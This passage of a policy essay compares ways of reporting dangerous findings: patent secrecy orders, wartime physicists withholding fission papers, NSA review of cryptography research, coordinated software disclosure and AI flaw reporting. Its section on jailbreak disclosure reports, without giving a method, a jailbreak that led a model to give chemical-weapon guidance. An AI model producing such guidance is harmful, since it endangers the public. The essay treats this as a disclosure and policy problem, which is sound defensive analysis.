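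The wartime costs cannot be assumed to apply unchanged today, because most orders now go to government laboratories and contractors, and Gross found that contractors were the firms least affected. The costs are probably highest for the few private inventors who receive orders, since they have no government customer to make up for the lost market.

### A duty to report nuclear inventions

The Atomic Energy Act closes the gap that the Davida case exposed by requiring inventors who don't seek a patent to report their nuclear inventions. They must report within 180 days of discovering, or first having reason to believe, that the invention has a nuclear use. The Patent Office must also give the nuclear authorities access to relevant patent applications.

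The Act's ban on weapon patents is narrow. Someone who invents a better reactor part can still patent it, but the patent gives no rights over its use in a weapon. *Legislative Implementation of Flexibilities*, a catalogue from the UN's World Intellectual Property Organization, lists these rules and the Invention Secrecy Act together as security exceptions to patent law.

The Act provides for payment in several ways. When Congress cancelled existing patents on weapon inventions, it promised their owners just compensation. The owner of a nuclear patent that the government opens to others by compulsory licence can claim a reasonable royalty. Inventors who qualify for neither can receive only the discretionary award. In setting the amounts, officials can consider how much of the research federal money paid for.

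This is a rare case in which the law requires people to report private discoveries and also provides for payment. The money makes the duty fairer and gives people less reason to evade it. An inventor who expects no payment might choose to overlook an invention's nuclear use.

### What a secrecy order would miss in AI

A secrecy order would restrict the spread of a dangerous capability finding much better than a patent would. A handful of defence officials would read the finding and sign for it, and the developer could not publish it. But only a patent application triggers an order, so a developer could keep a finding to itself by not filing. Most findings would never enter the system because they are not patentable. Unpatentable findings would also not qualify for compensation, since the right to it begins only when an application otherwise qualifies for a patent.

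A new technique for drawing out a dangerous ability might be patentable, but its inventor would have good reason not to file. Suppose the technique would earn 100 with a patent and 60 as a trade secret, and that under an order the inventor would earn only the compensation, c. If p is the chance of an order, filing pays when

(1 − p)·100 + p·c > 60

Ordinary inventors face a tiny risk, so the left side is almost 100 and they file. If the technique is plainly dangerous and p is 0.5, filing without compensation brings an expected 50, so the inventor keeps the technique secret. Compensation of more than 20 would reverse the decision, but only if the inventor believes it will be paid. These numbers are invented, but they show how uncertain payment can discourage the inventors whom the government most wants to hear from while leaving everyone else's incentives almost unchanged.

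Even if a developer filed a patent application, the information would reach only some of the people who need it. The Invention Secrecy Act lets defence agencies read the application and provides payment if the government uses the invention, but it doesn't require anyone to prepare defences or warn other companies. A secrecy order would also stop the developer from warning those companies itself.

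The Act's permits offer a partial way round this. An inventor can petition to disclose the invention to particular people, stating the reason and any security clearances those people hold. An AI reporting system could use the same method to share a finding with vetted staff at other developers, but it would need to work faster than a petition that a defence agency must first consider.

The Atomic Energy Act is the better model for reaching a developer that would rather keep quiet, because its duty to report doesn't depend on a patent application. However, its 180-day deadline would be far too slow for AI, where a competitor may reach the same capability in that time. Nuclear inventions are also easier to define than dangerous capabilities, which may show up only when somebody tests for them. If the duty began when a developer had "reason to believe" a model was dangerous, developers could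 avoid it by not testing, unless the law also required the tests.

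## Scientists who agreed to hold back papers on fission and cryptography

Researchers have sometimes withheld dangerous results from publication without being legally required to. American nuclear physicists did so from 1940 until after the Second World War, and they still received credit for being first. From 1981, many cryptographers let the NSA read their papers before publication, and they avoided a law that would have forced them to do so.

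### Szilard's failed pact of 1939

In the mid-1930s, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard tried official secrecy first, patenting his ideas for a nuclear chain reaction and persuading the British government to keep the patent secret, as Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret*. He also proposed that physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction was unworkable, and the idea of secrecy in science was foreign to them.

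News of uranium fission, the splitting of uranium atoms by neutrons, reached New York in January 1939 and made a chain reaction seem much more plausible. One would be possible if each split atom released enough neutrons to split others. On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a rival group in Paris, that physicists might need to stop publishing on this question. He promised to cable if they agreed to stop. Two days later Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, wrote to Joliot about his own fission research and did not mention secrecy. No cable came, and in March Joliot's group published its finding that fission does release neutrons.

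The Columbia physicists had found the same thing and sent their papers to the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal. Fermi thought secrecy violated scientific morality, but he agreed to follow the majority and asked the journal to wait. On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a fuller proposal to Paris. Authors would send papers to journals as usual, which would establish who was first, but the journals would hold them until it was safe to print them. Cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would meanwhile exchange manuscripts.

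Two prominent British physicists promised to support the pact on fission papers, a laboratory in Washington agreed to hold back future papers, and Niels Bohr joined despite his doubts. Joliot refused because his group believed in open science and expected withheld manuscripts to leak to Germany and the Soviet Union. The group also doubted that every laboratory would keep to a pact proposed, as far as they knew, by two refugees with only loose ties to Columbia. If others published first, the French might lose the funding they needed to develop nuclear power. A mistaken American press report had also led them to think that the Washington laboratory had already announced their discovery.

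Columbia then released its papers. On 22 April the French published an estimate that each fission released between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany warned their governments, and both countries began official research.

The French thought they were competing with laboratories everywhere, but Weart found only one other group, at Columbia, doing a similar experiment. If each other group has a 90% chance of staying silent, independently of the rest, the secret has a 90% chance of surviving when there is one other group. With 20, the chance falls to 12%, and a group that holds back will probably just lose the race to publish.

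### Breit's committee

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission, but Americans mostly continued. Szilard asked the US government's uranium committee to act and suggested extra pay for young physicists, who would lose the most by not publishing because they had not yet established their reputations. The committee did nothing, and in April 1940 an admiral attending one of its meetings suggested that the physicists censor themselves.

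A month later Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that a nuclear reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element that could itself undergo fission. The element was plutonium, and Turner had unknowingly described the easiest route to an atomic bomb. Szilard persuaded him to have the *Physical Review* delay the paper. But on 15 June the same journal printed a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley, who had observed the first step of Turner's process without seeing its connection with fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested its publication.

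By then Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, was organising a remedy through the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official history of the bomb project, calls the resulting body the "Reference Committee". Breit asked journal editors to send it papers on fission before publishing them. Committee members read the papers by post, released the harmless ones and circulated sensitive ones to a limited number of researchers. Breit told editors that he expected to publish the held papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. The original dates would let authors prove priority despite the delay. Within weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission, with no government participation.

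The physicists still received credit for the work they held back. Glenn Seaborg and colleagues submitted two letters reporting the discovery of plutonium in January and March 1941, and the *Physical Review* printed them in April 1946. APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024) describes how the journal's editor, John Tate, listed 18 held papers for release that spring after consulting their authors, who were all in favour. Richard Tolman, who had chaired the bomb project's declassification committee, told Tate that neither he nor the authors were legally required to ask permission, but that he thought it prudent to take advice. Seaborg and Edwin McMillan shared a Nobel Prize in 1951, so the five-year delay seems to have done them little harm.

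### What foreign governments learned from the silence

The physicists' best-known success in keeping a secret came before Breit's committee began work, and it may owe a lot to luck. In spring 1940 Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs almost no neutrons. This made it suitable as a moderator, which slows neutrons in a reactor so that they split more uranium. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to hide the result, but George Pegram, a senior colleague at Columbia, persuaded him to withhold it. Later that year German scientists measured the same quantity, wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity. The secrecy mattered because Fermi's figure would have exposed their mistake, and Weart suggests that publishing it might conceivably have changed the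 course of the war.

In 1940 Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak reported in the *Physical Review* that uranium sometimes splits spontaneously. American physicists should have been very interested, but they published no response. According to the American physicist Herbert York, this silence helped convince the Soviets that the United States had a large secret project. JF Ptak Science Books, a bookseller's blog, traces the story through York to the Soviet physicist Igor Golovin, so it is third-hand, but plausible. TIME reported that the National Academy of Sciences had publicly announced the censorship, and that the *Physical Review* had shrunk from two issues a month to one. Breit's committee could hide the details of the research, but the gap in the journals was the kind of clue that creates Bostrom's attention hazard.

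### The NSA and the cryptographers

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers to warn that its cryptography papers might break arms export law. Journalists found that he worked for the NSA, which said he had acted on his own. Martin Hellman of Stanford still gave a conference talk that October. Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets* (2014) recounts that he presented his students' work for them because the university's lawyer thought it would be harder to justify paying their legal bills than a professor's. The Davida secrecy order followed in 1978 and worsened relations between the NSA and researchers.

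The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, first wanted a law to control cryptographic research, but neither Congress nor the Carter administration wanted one. The existing export rules were no substitute. *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* (Pierce, 1984) cites a 1978 Justice Department memorandum which concluded that using those rules to stop private researchers from publishing was unconstitutional. Hellman also warned Inman that researchers who resented a law would "give 100 talks" before submitting a paper.

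The American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980 at Inman's request. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists and the NSA's chief lawyer. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, reports that the members, none of whom had sought a security clearance, considered and rejected compulsory review, partly because they could not judge how much secrecy was needed.

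Under the plan they published in 1981, authors would send a manuscript to the NSA when they submitted it to a journal. The agency would reply promptly and explain, as far as it could, any changes it wanted. An author who disagreed could ask for a review by five people, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Authors and journals could ignore the result. Inman had warned that he would seek legislation if the two sides could not agree, so part of what the cryptographers gained was protection from the NSA itself.

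Davida, a member of the group, dissented. He argued that basic research was hard to separate from knowledge useful against real systems, and that voluntary review could lead to compulsory review. He also thought that poorly protected private computers were a greater danger to the country than published research. The NSA, by contrast, worried that a "blockbuster" result might spread before anyone could stop it, because the agency saw papers only when the journals' reviewers did.

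The NSA asked for few changes. Wallerstein counted about 46 papers submitted by 1982. The NSA had raised concerns about two, and the authors resolved both cases with the agency. In *Zero Knowledge and the Department of Defense*, Landau puts the early total at 35, also with two requests for changes. She reports that researchers had submitted more than 500 papers by January 1988. The NSA would say only that it had asked for changes in "a small number", and at least one researcher had withheld a paper at its request. In 1989 the agency said it approved about 93% of papers. If that rate applied to the first 500, the agency objected to about 35.

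Pierce declared the scheme a failure in 1984 and quoted a judgement that researchers had "all but officially ignored" it. That verdict looks premature, because 500 papers in seven years is about 70 a year, in a field that had produced fewer than 100 a year at the start.

Cooperation also had an unexpected benefit. Adi Shamir and two Israeli colleagues had devised a way to prove one's identity without revealing a password, and had already presented it at conferences when the Army obtained a secrecy order on it in January 1987. American computer scientists telephoned the NSA, and within two days the government rescinded the order. The NSA would not comment, but Shamir publicly thanked it for its help.

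A 1989 case showed the limits of the arrangement. Ralph Merkle, one of Hellman's former students, had written a paper at Xerox on fast, cheap encryption, and Xerox said the NSA had asked it not to publish. *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections* (Markoff, 1989) reports that a reviewer who objected to the request gave a copy to John Gilmore, a computer consultant, who sent it to more than 8,000 sites around the world. Merkle disagreed with the release, and the NSA said it had no record of reviewing the paper. Gilmore faced no charges. In a post defending his action, Gilmore (1989) wrote that the bureaucracy had no legal power to stop people who followed the published rules.

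No one seems to have formally ended the review. USACM (1994), a policy committee of computer scientists, found the planned two-year trial still running and reported no long-term chilling effect on research. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) also described it as still in effect. Inman, however, recalled that it "fell apart" after about a decade because the uses of cryptography had multiplied. The procedure probably still existed formally after the field had outgrown it. By then the government had a stronger tool in export controls. Diffie and Landau explain in *September 11th Did Not Change Cryptography Policy* that the government used them to limit the encryption companies could sell because it could not control what researchers published.

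### Whether AI developers could make a similar pact

Both arrangements worked best while few people had to cooperate. Wallerstein thought cryptography was a special case because it had only a few dozen researchers, few problem papers and a reviewing agency that understood the work. The physicists also had a common enemy. Ernest Lawrence, head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit in 1940 that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier, before the country was "essentially on a war basis". The cryptographers had no comparable enemy, which may be why Inman needed the threat of a law.

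AI has few leading developers, so a pact among them would not need the agreement of hundreds of laboratories. They might all want to keep a weapon method from terrorists, but each one's most immediate opponent is another developer. Independent rediscovery is also a serious problem. Schneier (1998) reports in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* that the British codebreaking agency GCHQ said it had invented public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret key, several years before academics did. The academics found it even though GCHQ had kept it secret, and a capable AI competitor might need only months to rediscover a withheld finding.

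Preserving credit would do less for companies than it did for physicists, because a developer loses little by keeping a dangerous capability finding out of print and may even gain if its rivals remain ignorant. The exchange of manuscripts between laboratories would be the harder part of Szilard's plan to copy. A rival that reads the finding could build the same ability and sell it, and a date of receipt would not restore the lost revenue. The closest precedent is Joliot, who had funding for nuclear power at stake and refused. Developers do sometimes give up revenue for safety, as Google and Anthropic did when they held back models in 2026, but each was deciding about its own product and did not have to share anything with a competitor.

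Developers would also have to agree on who should read the findings. Breit's physicists judged colleagues' papers and had no competing products to sell, but staff from AI companies would have them. A government agency avoids that conflict but may have others. The NSA wanted to keep reading foreign messages, which gave it a reason to see strong public encryption mainly as a threat. Inman later told Stanford Magazine that encryption had spread more slowly than he feared, and that he would now be interested in how quickly researchers could make it available to protect companies and the government. If researchers had deferred to the NSA more completely, it might have delayed the defences he came to want.

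## Coordinated disclosure of software flaws

In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, a person who finds a software flaw reports it privately to those who can fix it, then publishes it after a fix or a deadline. Security researchers call the agreed period of silence an embargo. Finders usually set a date for publication, whereas Breit's physicists agreed to hold back papers without knowing when they could publish them.

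### From private report to publication

The finder first contacts the vendor, meaning the company or volunteer project that maintains the software. Google Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' software, sends the vendor a detailed technical description and often suggests a patch, according to its guide to its disclosure policy (2019). At curl, a file-transfer program with perhaps 30 billion installations, founder Daniel Stenberg and his colleagues then check the claim, judge its severity, write a patch, work out when the bug entered the code and draft an advisory explaining it (Stenberg, *The pressure*, 2026).

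If the vendor doesn't answer, the finder can turn to a coordinator. The best known is CERT/CC, based at Carnegie Mellon University, which has handled such cases since 1988. CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* explains that its staff try to verify the report and then decide whether to take the case. If they take it, they contact the vendor and plan to publish 45 days after their first contact attempt. A coordinator is especially useful when a flaw affects many vendors, because the finder may not know who they all are.

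Other people may need to know about a flaw before the embargo ends, and coordinators disagree about whom to tell. Under CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, staff generally inform anyone they trust who can contribute to a solution, including vendors of unaffected products and critical infrastructure sites they believe are at risk. Project Zero refuses by default to share its reports with third parties. It has seen such sharing lead to leaks, slower patches and inconsistent decisions about whom to include.

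Once the vendor releases a fix, it assigns the flaw a CVE identifier, a number in a shared international catalogue, so that everyone can refer to the flaw by the same name. If the vendor can't or won't, CERT/CC assigns one. The record then passes to the US government's National Vulnerability Database, according to CERT/CC's diagram of the process. The finder or coordinator publishes the details at about the same time or some weeks later. Project Zero argues that withholding them for longer mainly hurts defenders, because attackers study patches and quickly work out what was wrong.

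### Why vendors meet deadlines

CERT/CC and Project Zero both publish on a deadline, but their rules differ.

| | CERT/CC | Google Project Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Normal deadline | 45 days | 90 days |
| Vendor fixes the flaw in time | Timing open to negotiation | Details follow 30 days after the fix |
| No fix by the deadline | Publishes anyway | Publishes, unless a fix is due within 14 days |
| Attackers already use the flaw | May publish sooner | 7-day deadline |

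For over a decade before Project Zero existed, its researchers let vendors choose when to publish flaws. Many fixes took more than six months, and some never came. The vendor pays for a fix, but its users suffer most of the harm if attackers strike first. Users also can't complain about a delay they don't know about.

A publication deadline makes a vendor's delay visible. An outside finder who has promised to publish raises q, the chance of exposure in the earlier reporting condition, from 0.2 to almost 1, so a vendor that delays a fix can expect to bear nearly all of the loss from exposure instead of a fifth of it. The threat works best when the finder rarely makes exceptions. Project Zero had extended its deadlines in only 10 of 2,103 cases, including that of Spectre and Meltdown, two unusually hard-to-fix flaws in processor design, which were given 216 days.

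By July 2025, vendors had met the deadline for 95.5% of the 2,131 flaws Project Zero counted. About one in eight fixes since 2015 has relied on the 14-day extension, which the team introduced that year. Project Zero also reports that one vendor became 40% faster at responding to bugs in the same product over seven years. These are Google's own figures, and they don't include a comparison with similar flaws reported without a deadline. Project Zero also understands that some vendors prioritize its reports over those without a deadline, which may explain part of the improvement.

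Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) provide more systematic evidence in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*. They combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a security website, to see how disclosure affected the time vendors took to release a patch. After disclosure, a vendor that had not yet patched was nearly two and a half times as likely to do so at any given moment. For example, if a vendor had a 1% chance of releasing a patch each day, half of such patches would arrive within about 69 days. If disclosure raised the daily chance to 2.4%, half would arrive within about 29 days.

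The study also found that vendors patched severe flaws faster, and that they responded more slowly to flaws that CERT/CC had not disclosed. Vendors may therefore take a warning from a respected coordinator more seriously than one from a stranger. But disclosure wasn't random, and finders may have published sooner when they expected a quick fix, which would exaggerate disclosure's apparent effect. The study also measures the effect of publication, whereas a deadline is meant to work before anything becomes public.

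Some vendors still miss the deadline, and publication then gives attackers information before users have a patch. Project Zero argues that it typically reveals only one of the flaws needed for an attack, and that anyone skilled enough to complete the attack could find other bugs. CERT/CC says that if nobody offers responsible disclosure, frustrated finders publish anyway to pressure the vendor into acting. These are good reasons to accept the risk for most software bugs, but they hold only if the published details are of little use to an unskilled attacker.

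In July 2025 Project Zero began publishing a notice within about a week of reporting a flaw. The notice names the vendor, the affected product and the deadline but gives no technical details (Willis, 2025). The change addresses a delay further down the supply chain. A chip company may have a fix ready before phone makers that use its chips have added it to their own updates, and an early notice prompts the phone makers to ask about it. Willis, writing for the team, calls the notice "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". That seems fair for software, since people already expect a complicated product to have bugs.

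### Immunity, money and credit for finders

Testing someone else's system can break computer-crime law or a contract, so researchers need a safe harbour, a promise that they won't be punished if they meet stated conditions. Many vendors permit testing within set limits and promise not to sue researchers who respect them. In May 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people under the main anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, for good-faith security research. To qualify, researchers must try to avoid harm and use the results mainly to improve security, which excludes anyone who looks for flaws to extort money. Companies can still sue, and a later administration could withdraw the policy.

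A 2016 French law protects people who voluntarily report software flaws, whereas some other laws require vendors to report flaws to a government. According to HackerOne's *Global Vulnerability Policy Map*, the French law covers people who act in good faith and report only to ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency. This limits how many people learn of a flaw, but the finder must trust the agency to pass the information on.

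Many vendors also pay rewards called bug bounties. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* reported that the Internet Bug Bounty, which software companies fund to protect shared open-source code, paid researchers more than $1.5 million from 2012 until it paused in 2026. Giving researchers public credit costs much less, and CERT/CC does so when it publishes a flaw unless the reporter asks it not to. For a researcher looking for work, credit for finding a well-known flaw can be worth more than a small payment.

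### Too many reports

AI tools have made it much easier to find flaws, or to appear to. HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for other organisations, dates the change to February 2026 in *Navigating the AI Wave*. The CyberSec Guru's *What Happened to HackerOne?*, a secondary source, gives the company's figure for March as 46,947 submissions, 76% more than a year earlier. Only about a quarter were valid and exploitable, so reviewers had to reject roughly 35,000 reports that month.

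Google stopped accepting reports of product flaws through its open-source bounty programme on 1 October 2026. It blamed a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid" (quoted in Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). The obvious remedy is to make bad reports harder to send. HackerOne now checks people's identities before they can submit to a bounty programme, and its software automatically closes clear spam and duplicates.

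Valid reports are harder to deal with. Curl closed its own bounty after a run of worthless AI-written submissions, but Stenberg says that high-quality reports began to replace them in about March 2026. By late May curl was receiving more than one report a day, twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024. He wrote in *[Daniel's week] May 18, 2026* that 18 had arrived within 24 hours, as many as curl used to receive in two months. Nearly all the flaws confirmed in recent years were low or medium severity, but the maintainers still had to investigate each one.

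The maintainers refused all vulnerability reports in July 2026 so they could rest. Stenberg judged the break a great success and knew of no resulting attacks, though he said it was too soon to be sure. In October the project prepared to release fixes for 22 flaws at once, including one of high severity, and planned to warn Linux distributors and its paying customers first. The Internet Bug Bounty, which had spent 80% of its money on finding flaws and 20% on fixing them, paused because flaws had become easier to find than to fix.

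The flood of AI-generated bug reports has also weakened the case for embargoes. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports have made Linux* reported in May 2026 that Torvalds had called the project's private security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers were running the same AI tools on the same code and reporting the same bugs. The project's rules now require people who find bugs with AI to report them publicly. If several researchers can independently find a flaw in the same week, an attacker probably can too, so keeping it secret achieves little.

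As a rough calculation, if attackers have a 0.1% chance of finding a flaw on any given day, the flaw has a 91% chance of staying secret throughout a 90-day embargo. At 1% a day, that falls to 40%. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Stanley, 2026), an open-source coordinator with a 90-day limit described his projects' processes as "bursting at the seams" as they tried to manage the reports in private. Curl has since begun handling flaws of low and medium severity in the open and keeps only the serious ones secret. That seems a sensible way to ration private handling, since early exposure does the least harm when a flaw is minor.

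An agency receiving reports from a handful of AI developers would need staff to act on the good ones, even though it would not get tens of thousands of reports a month.

### Outsiders who find flaws in AI models

Researchers have tried to bring the same process to AI. Longpre and others argued in 2025 that AI flaw reporting was neither streamlined nor compatible between organisations. Their definition of a flaw included any behaviour that lets someone violate a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues then surveyed 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts for *FLARE-AI* (2026). Many AI researchers didn't know reporting channels existed. Only three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports, and the forms ranged from 7 fields to 53. The researchers found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors'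 models could plausibly have the same weakness.

FLARE-AI lets a researcher fill in one form and send it to any of dozens of developers, agencies and databases. It keeps no central store of reports, so a hacker can't steal them all from one place. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* had suggested a related design a year earlier, in 2025. Coordination centres would let recipients subscribe to topics, so a government agency could receive every report tagged as affecting cybersecurity.

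Easier forms don't remove the legal risk. A researcher who tests whether a model will produce harmful material may break the developer's usage policy, and the Justice Department's policy on security research may not cover such tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that safe harbours protect good-faith testers from account suspension as well as lawsuits, because a developer can stop most outside research by closing the researcher's account. The protection would cover only people who disclose responsibly and don't misuse sensitive information. Developers could offer most of it by contract without waiting for a law.

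Congress is considering a more modest plan. House Science Committee Republicans' *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* summarises a bill that would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology set up a voluntary reporting programme and a national database of AI flaws.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) sharply criticise current practice in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. Rich Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for their developers. They write that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Researchers with a jailbreak related to mass-casualty weapons must first be accepted into a bounty programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's terms forbid participants to reveal jailbreaks without its express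 consent, even after it has fixed them. The agreements also don't make clear whether a researcher may warn a second developer whose model has the same weakness.

Unlike software embargoes, these agreements don't end. They protect the public from premature disclosure, but they continue to protect the company from embarrassment after that danger has passed. Developers also grade the severity of jailbreaks themselves, often by unpublished criteria, and a company that boasts of its safeguards has a reason to understate how severe a jailbreak is.

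Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from any vulnerability programmes they have. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI a jailbreak that worked across many kinds of harmful request, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that some developers may prefer not to acknowledge such reports, because a record of the warning could help someone sue them for negligence. They offer no direct proof of that motive, and understaffing could also explain the lack of a response.

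Anthropic's programme for jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 that help with cyberattacks comes much closer to software practice. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a non-disclosure agreement, tell other affected developers, and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, though the company pays nothing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic opened the programme because of pressure after the government order that led it to disable the model in June. If they are right, developers may need outside pressure as well as goodwill to offer good disclosure terms.

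They propose a limited embargo run by a clearinghouse, which would receive reports, judge their urgency and warn all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time. Researchers could then publish, with credit and a bounty. Google has argued that disclosure programmes are the wrong tool for jailbreaks, because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples. An embargo makes most sense if they are right, because an embargo on a flaw that nobody can fix has no natural end.

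### When the finder is also the vendor

A jailbreak resembles a software flaw in that an outsider finds it and one company can usually address it. But the company that finds a dangerous capability is usually the one that developed the model, so nobody outside can threaten to publish, and q stays low. Safe harbours for hacking would not help either, because a developer already has permission to test its own model. It would instead want a restriction on how its report can be used.

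On 3 November 2026, Project Zero, an internal Google team, listed six flaws whose deadlines had passed without a fix, and five of them were in Google's own Android or Pixel products. A deadline set by colleagues therefore doesn't guarantee a prompt fix, though six cases are too few to show that companies treat their own researchers worse than outsiders. Encouragingly, Google lets the team publish evidence of the company's own delays. An AI developer could give its evaluators similar independence, provided that they had somewhere safe to send a finding.

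Publication itself is the larger problem, because no patch will make a published weapon method useless. Project Zero has defended publishing unpatched flaws on the grounds that only skilled attackers could exploit them, but that defence fails here because the worry is that a model could help people without those skills. Even a bare notice like the one Project Zero now issues could do harm. A notice that Apple has a bug in its image software gives an attacker almost nothing, but an announcement that a particular model can guide novices towards a pathogen carries the idea hazard that Bostrom described.

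Supporters of the analogy can reply that a patch is only one way to make a finding less dangerous. A developer can add safeguards or delay release, and defenders who have been warned can prepare in the meantime. The analogy is close for hacking ability, because software makers can use a model that is good at finding flaws to find and fix them before attackers get anything similar. This was the idea behind Anthropic's Project Glasswing. The shortage of people to write patches limits how many flaws they can fix in that time.

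The case for coordinated disclosure is weaker for biological weapons. A health agency that receives a warning can't release an update that makes a population immune, and better detection or vaccines may take years. How long an embargo is useful also depends on how soon a competitor develops the same capability. A fixed 90-day embargo could be far too short for defenders to prepare and still last longer than the capability stays secret.

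If the developer did not act by the deadline, the finding could go to more vetted readers instead of being published, for example from one agency to several. This would keep some of the pressure on the developer. It would work only if somebody outside the company already had the report, since otherwise nobody could start the countdown.

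## Governments as recipients of reports on software flaws and cyber threats

A government agency could hold the report and start the countdown, but governments also use software flaws to spy and sabotage. An intelligence service that learns of a flaw before users have a patch can help fix it or use it to break into those users' systems. It can't do both for long, because the patch would end its own access. Whoever reported the flaw usually can't tell which the service has chosen.

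The table compares four ways of handling this conflict.

| Regime | Who must report, and when | Who receives the report | Main limit on the recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's 2021 rules | Companies, within 48 hours | Industry ministry | No evident barrier to intelligence use |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers, with a first warning within 24 hours | National response teams and the EU's cybersecurity agency | Teams may delay passing on sensitive reports |
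| US Vulnerabilities Equities Process | Federal agencies, as soon as practicable | A board of agencies | The board must weigh disclosure against secret use |
| US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act | Nobody; companies volunteer | Federal agencies and other companies | Limits on use by regulators |

### China's 48-hour rule

Until 2021, reporting software flaws to the Chinese government was voluntary. *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023) describes rules that, since September 2021, have required companies doing business in China to report flaws to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, whether they find the flaws themselves or hear about them from outside researchers. Researchers may not publish a flaw before a patch is available unless they coordinate with both the product's owner and the ministry, and they may not publish code that demonstrates an attack. Coordinated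 disclosure has similar embargoes, but it doesn't normally require anyone to tell a government about an unpatched flaw.

The industry ministry must share the reports with the police ministry and with CNCERT/CC, China's national computer emergency team. CNCERT/CC runs a database that supplies information on flaws to partner organisations. The partners include the Beijing office of a bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, and a military contractor with links to the hack of the US insurer Anthem. Cary and Del Rosso obtained membership lists for four of the industry ministry's five specialised databases. Of the 103 companies on those lists, 48 also contribute to a separate database that the Ministry of State Security runs.

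These links show that reports can reach Chinese spies, but not which flaws the spies have used. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, stated without qualification in *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) that the security ministry exploits flaws submitted to the government. The public evidence is more indirect. In 2017, before the 48-hour rule, the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future found statistical signs that the ministry had delayed publishing serious flaws while its hackers used them. Microsoft reported in 2022 that Chinese groups were using more previously unknown flaws and called the new rules a likely cause, but it had less than a year of data.

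Fewer flaws became public after the rules took effect. CNCERT/CC's database for industrial control systems, which run equipment such as pumps and power stations, published a few hundred flaws a year from 2018 to 2020 and only ten in 2022. Cary and Del Rosso infer that the ministry wasn't passing reports to manufacturers, because manufacturers who received them should have released patches, and the flaws would then have appeared in the database. One foreign company said it reported flaws in its products to the ministry but received nothing back about those that others had found, while reports from China fell sharply. This is a single anonymous account, and researchers may also have become less willing to report at all.

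The system may still help Chinese defenders. A security company with early access to flaw reports can write rules to detect attacks before a patch exists, although Cary and Del Rosso couldn't confirm that companies have this access. They advise the United States not to copy the system. They cite figures showing that vendors took about nine days to patch a reported flaw in 2018 and 2019, which would leave a government little time to use the information defensively. A central store that also recorded attacks on companies' customers would be valuable to foreign spies, who could learn which of their operations defenders had noticed.

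In late 2021 a researcher at Alibaba Cloud found a serious flaw in Log4j, a free logging tool that a huge number of programs use. Alibaba followed the norms of coordinated disclosure and reported it to the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains Log4j. Chinese regulators then suspended a partnership with the company because it had failed to report the flaw to them. Cary and Del Rosso take this as a sign that the duty to report also covers flaws in other people's software. The suspension was a fairly mild penalty, but it gave every other company in China a reason to report flaws to the ministry before telling the developers who could fix them.

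### The EU's duty to report flaws under attack

The EU's duty is much narrower. Under Article 14 of the Cyber Resilience Act, manufacturers must report a flaw only if a malicious actor is already exploiting it. They must also report severe incidents that affect a product's security. At least one attacker therefore knows about any flaw before it is reported to the authorities, though many more could still learn of it from a leak. The duty took effect on 11 September 2026, as the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026) confirmed that day.

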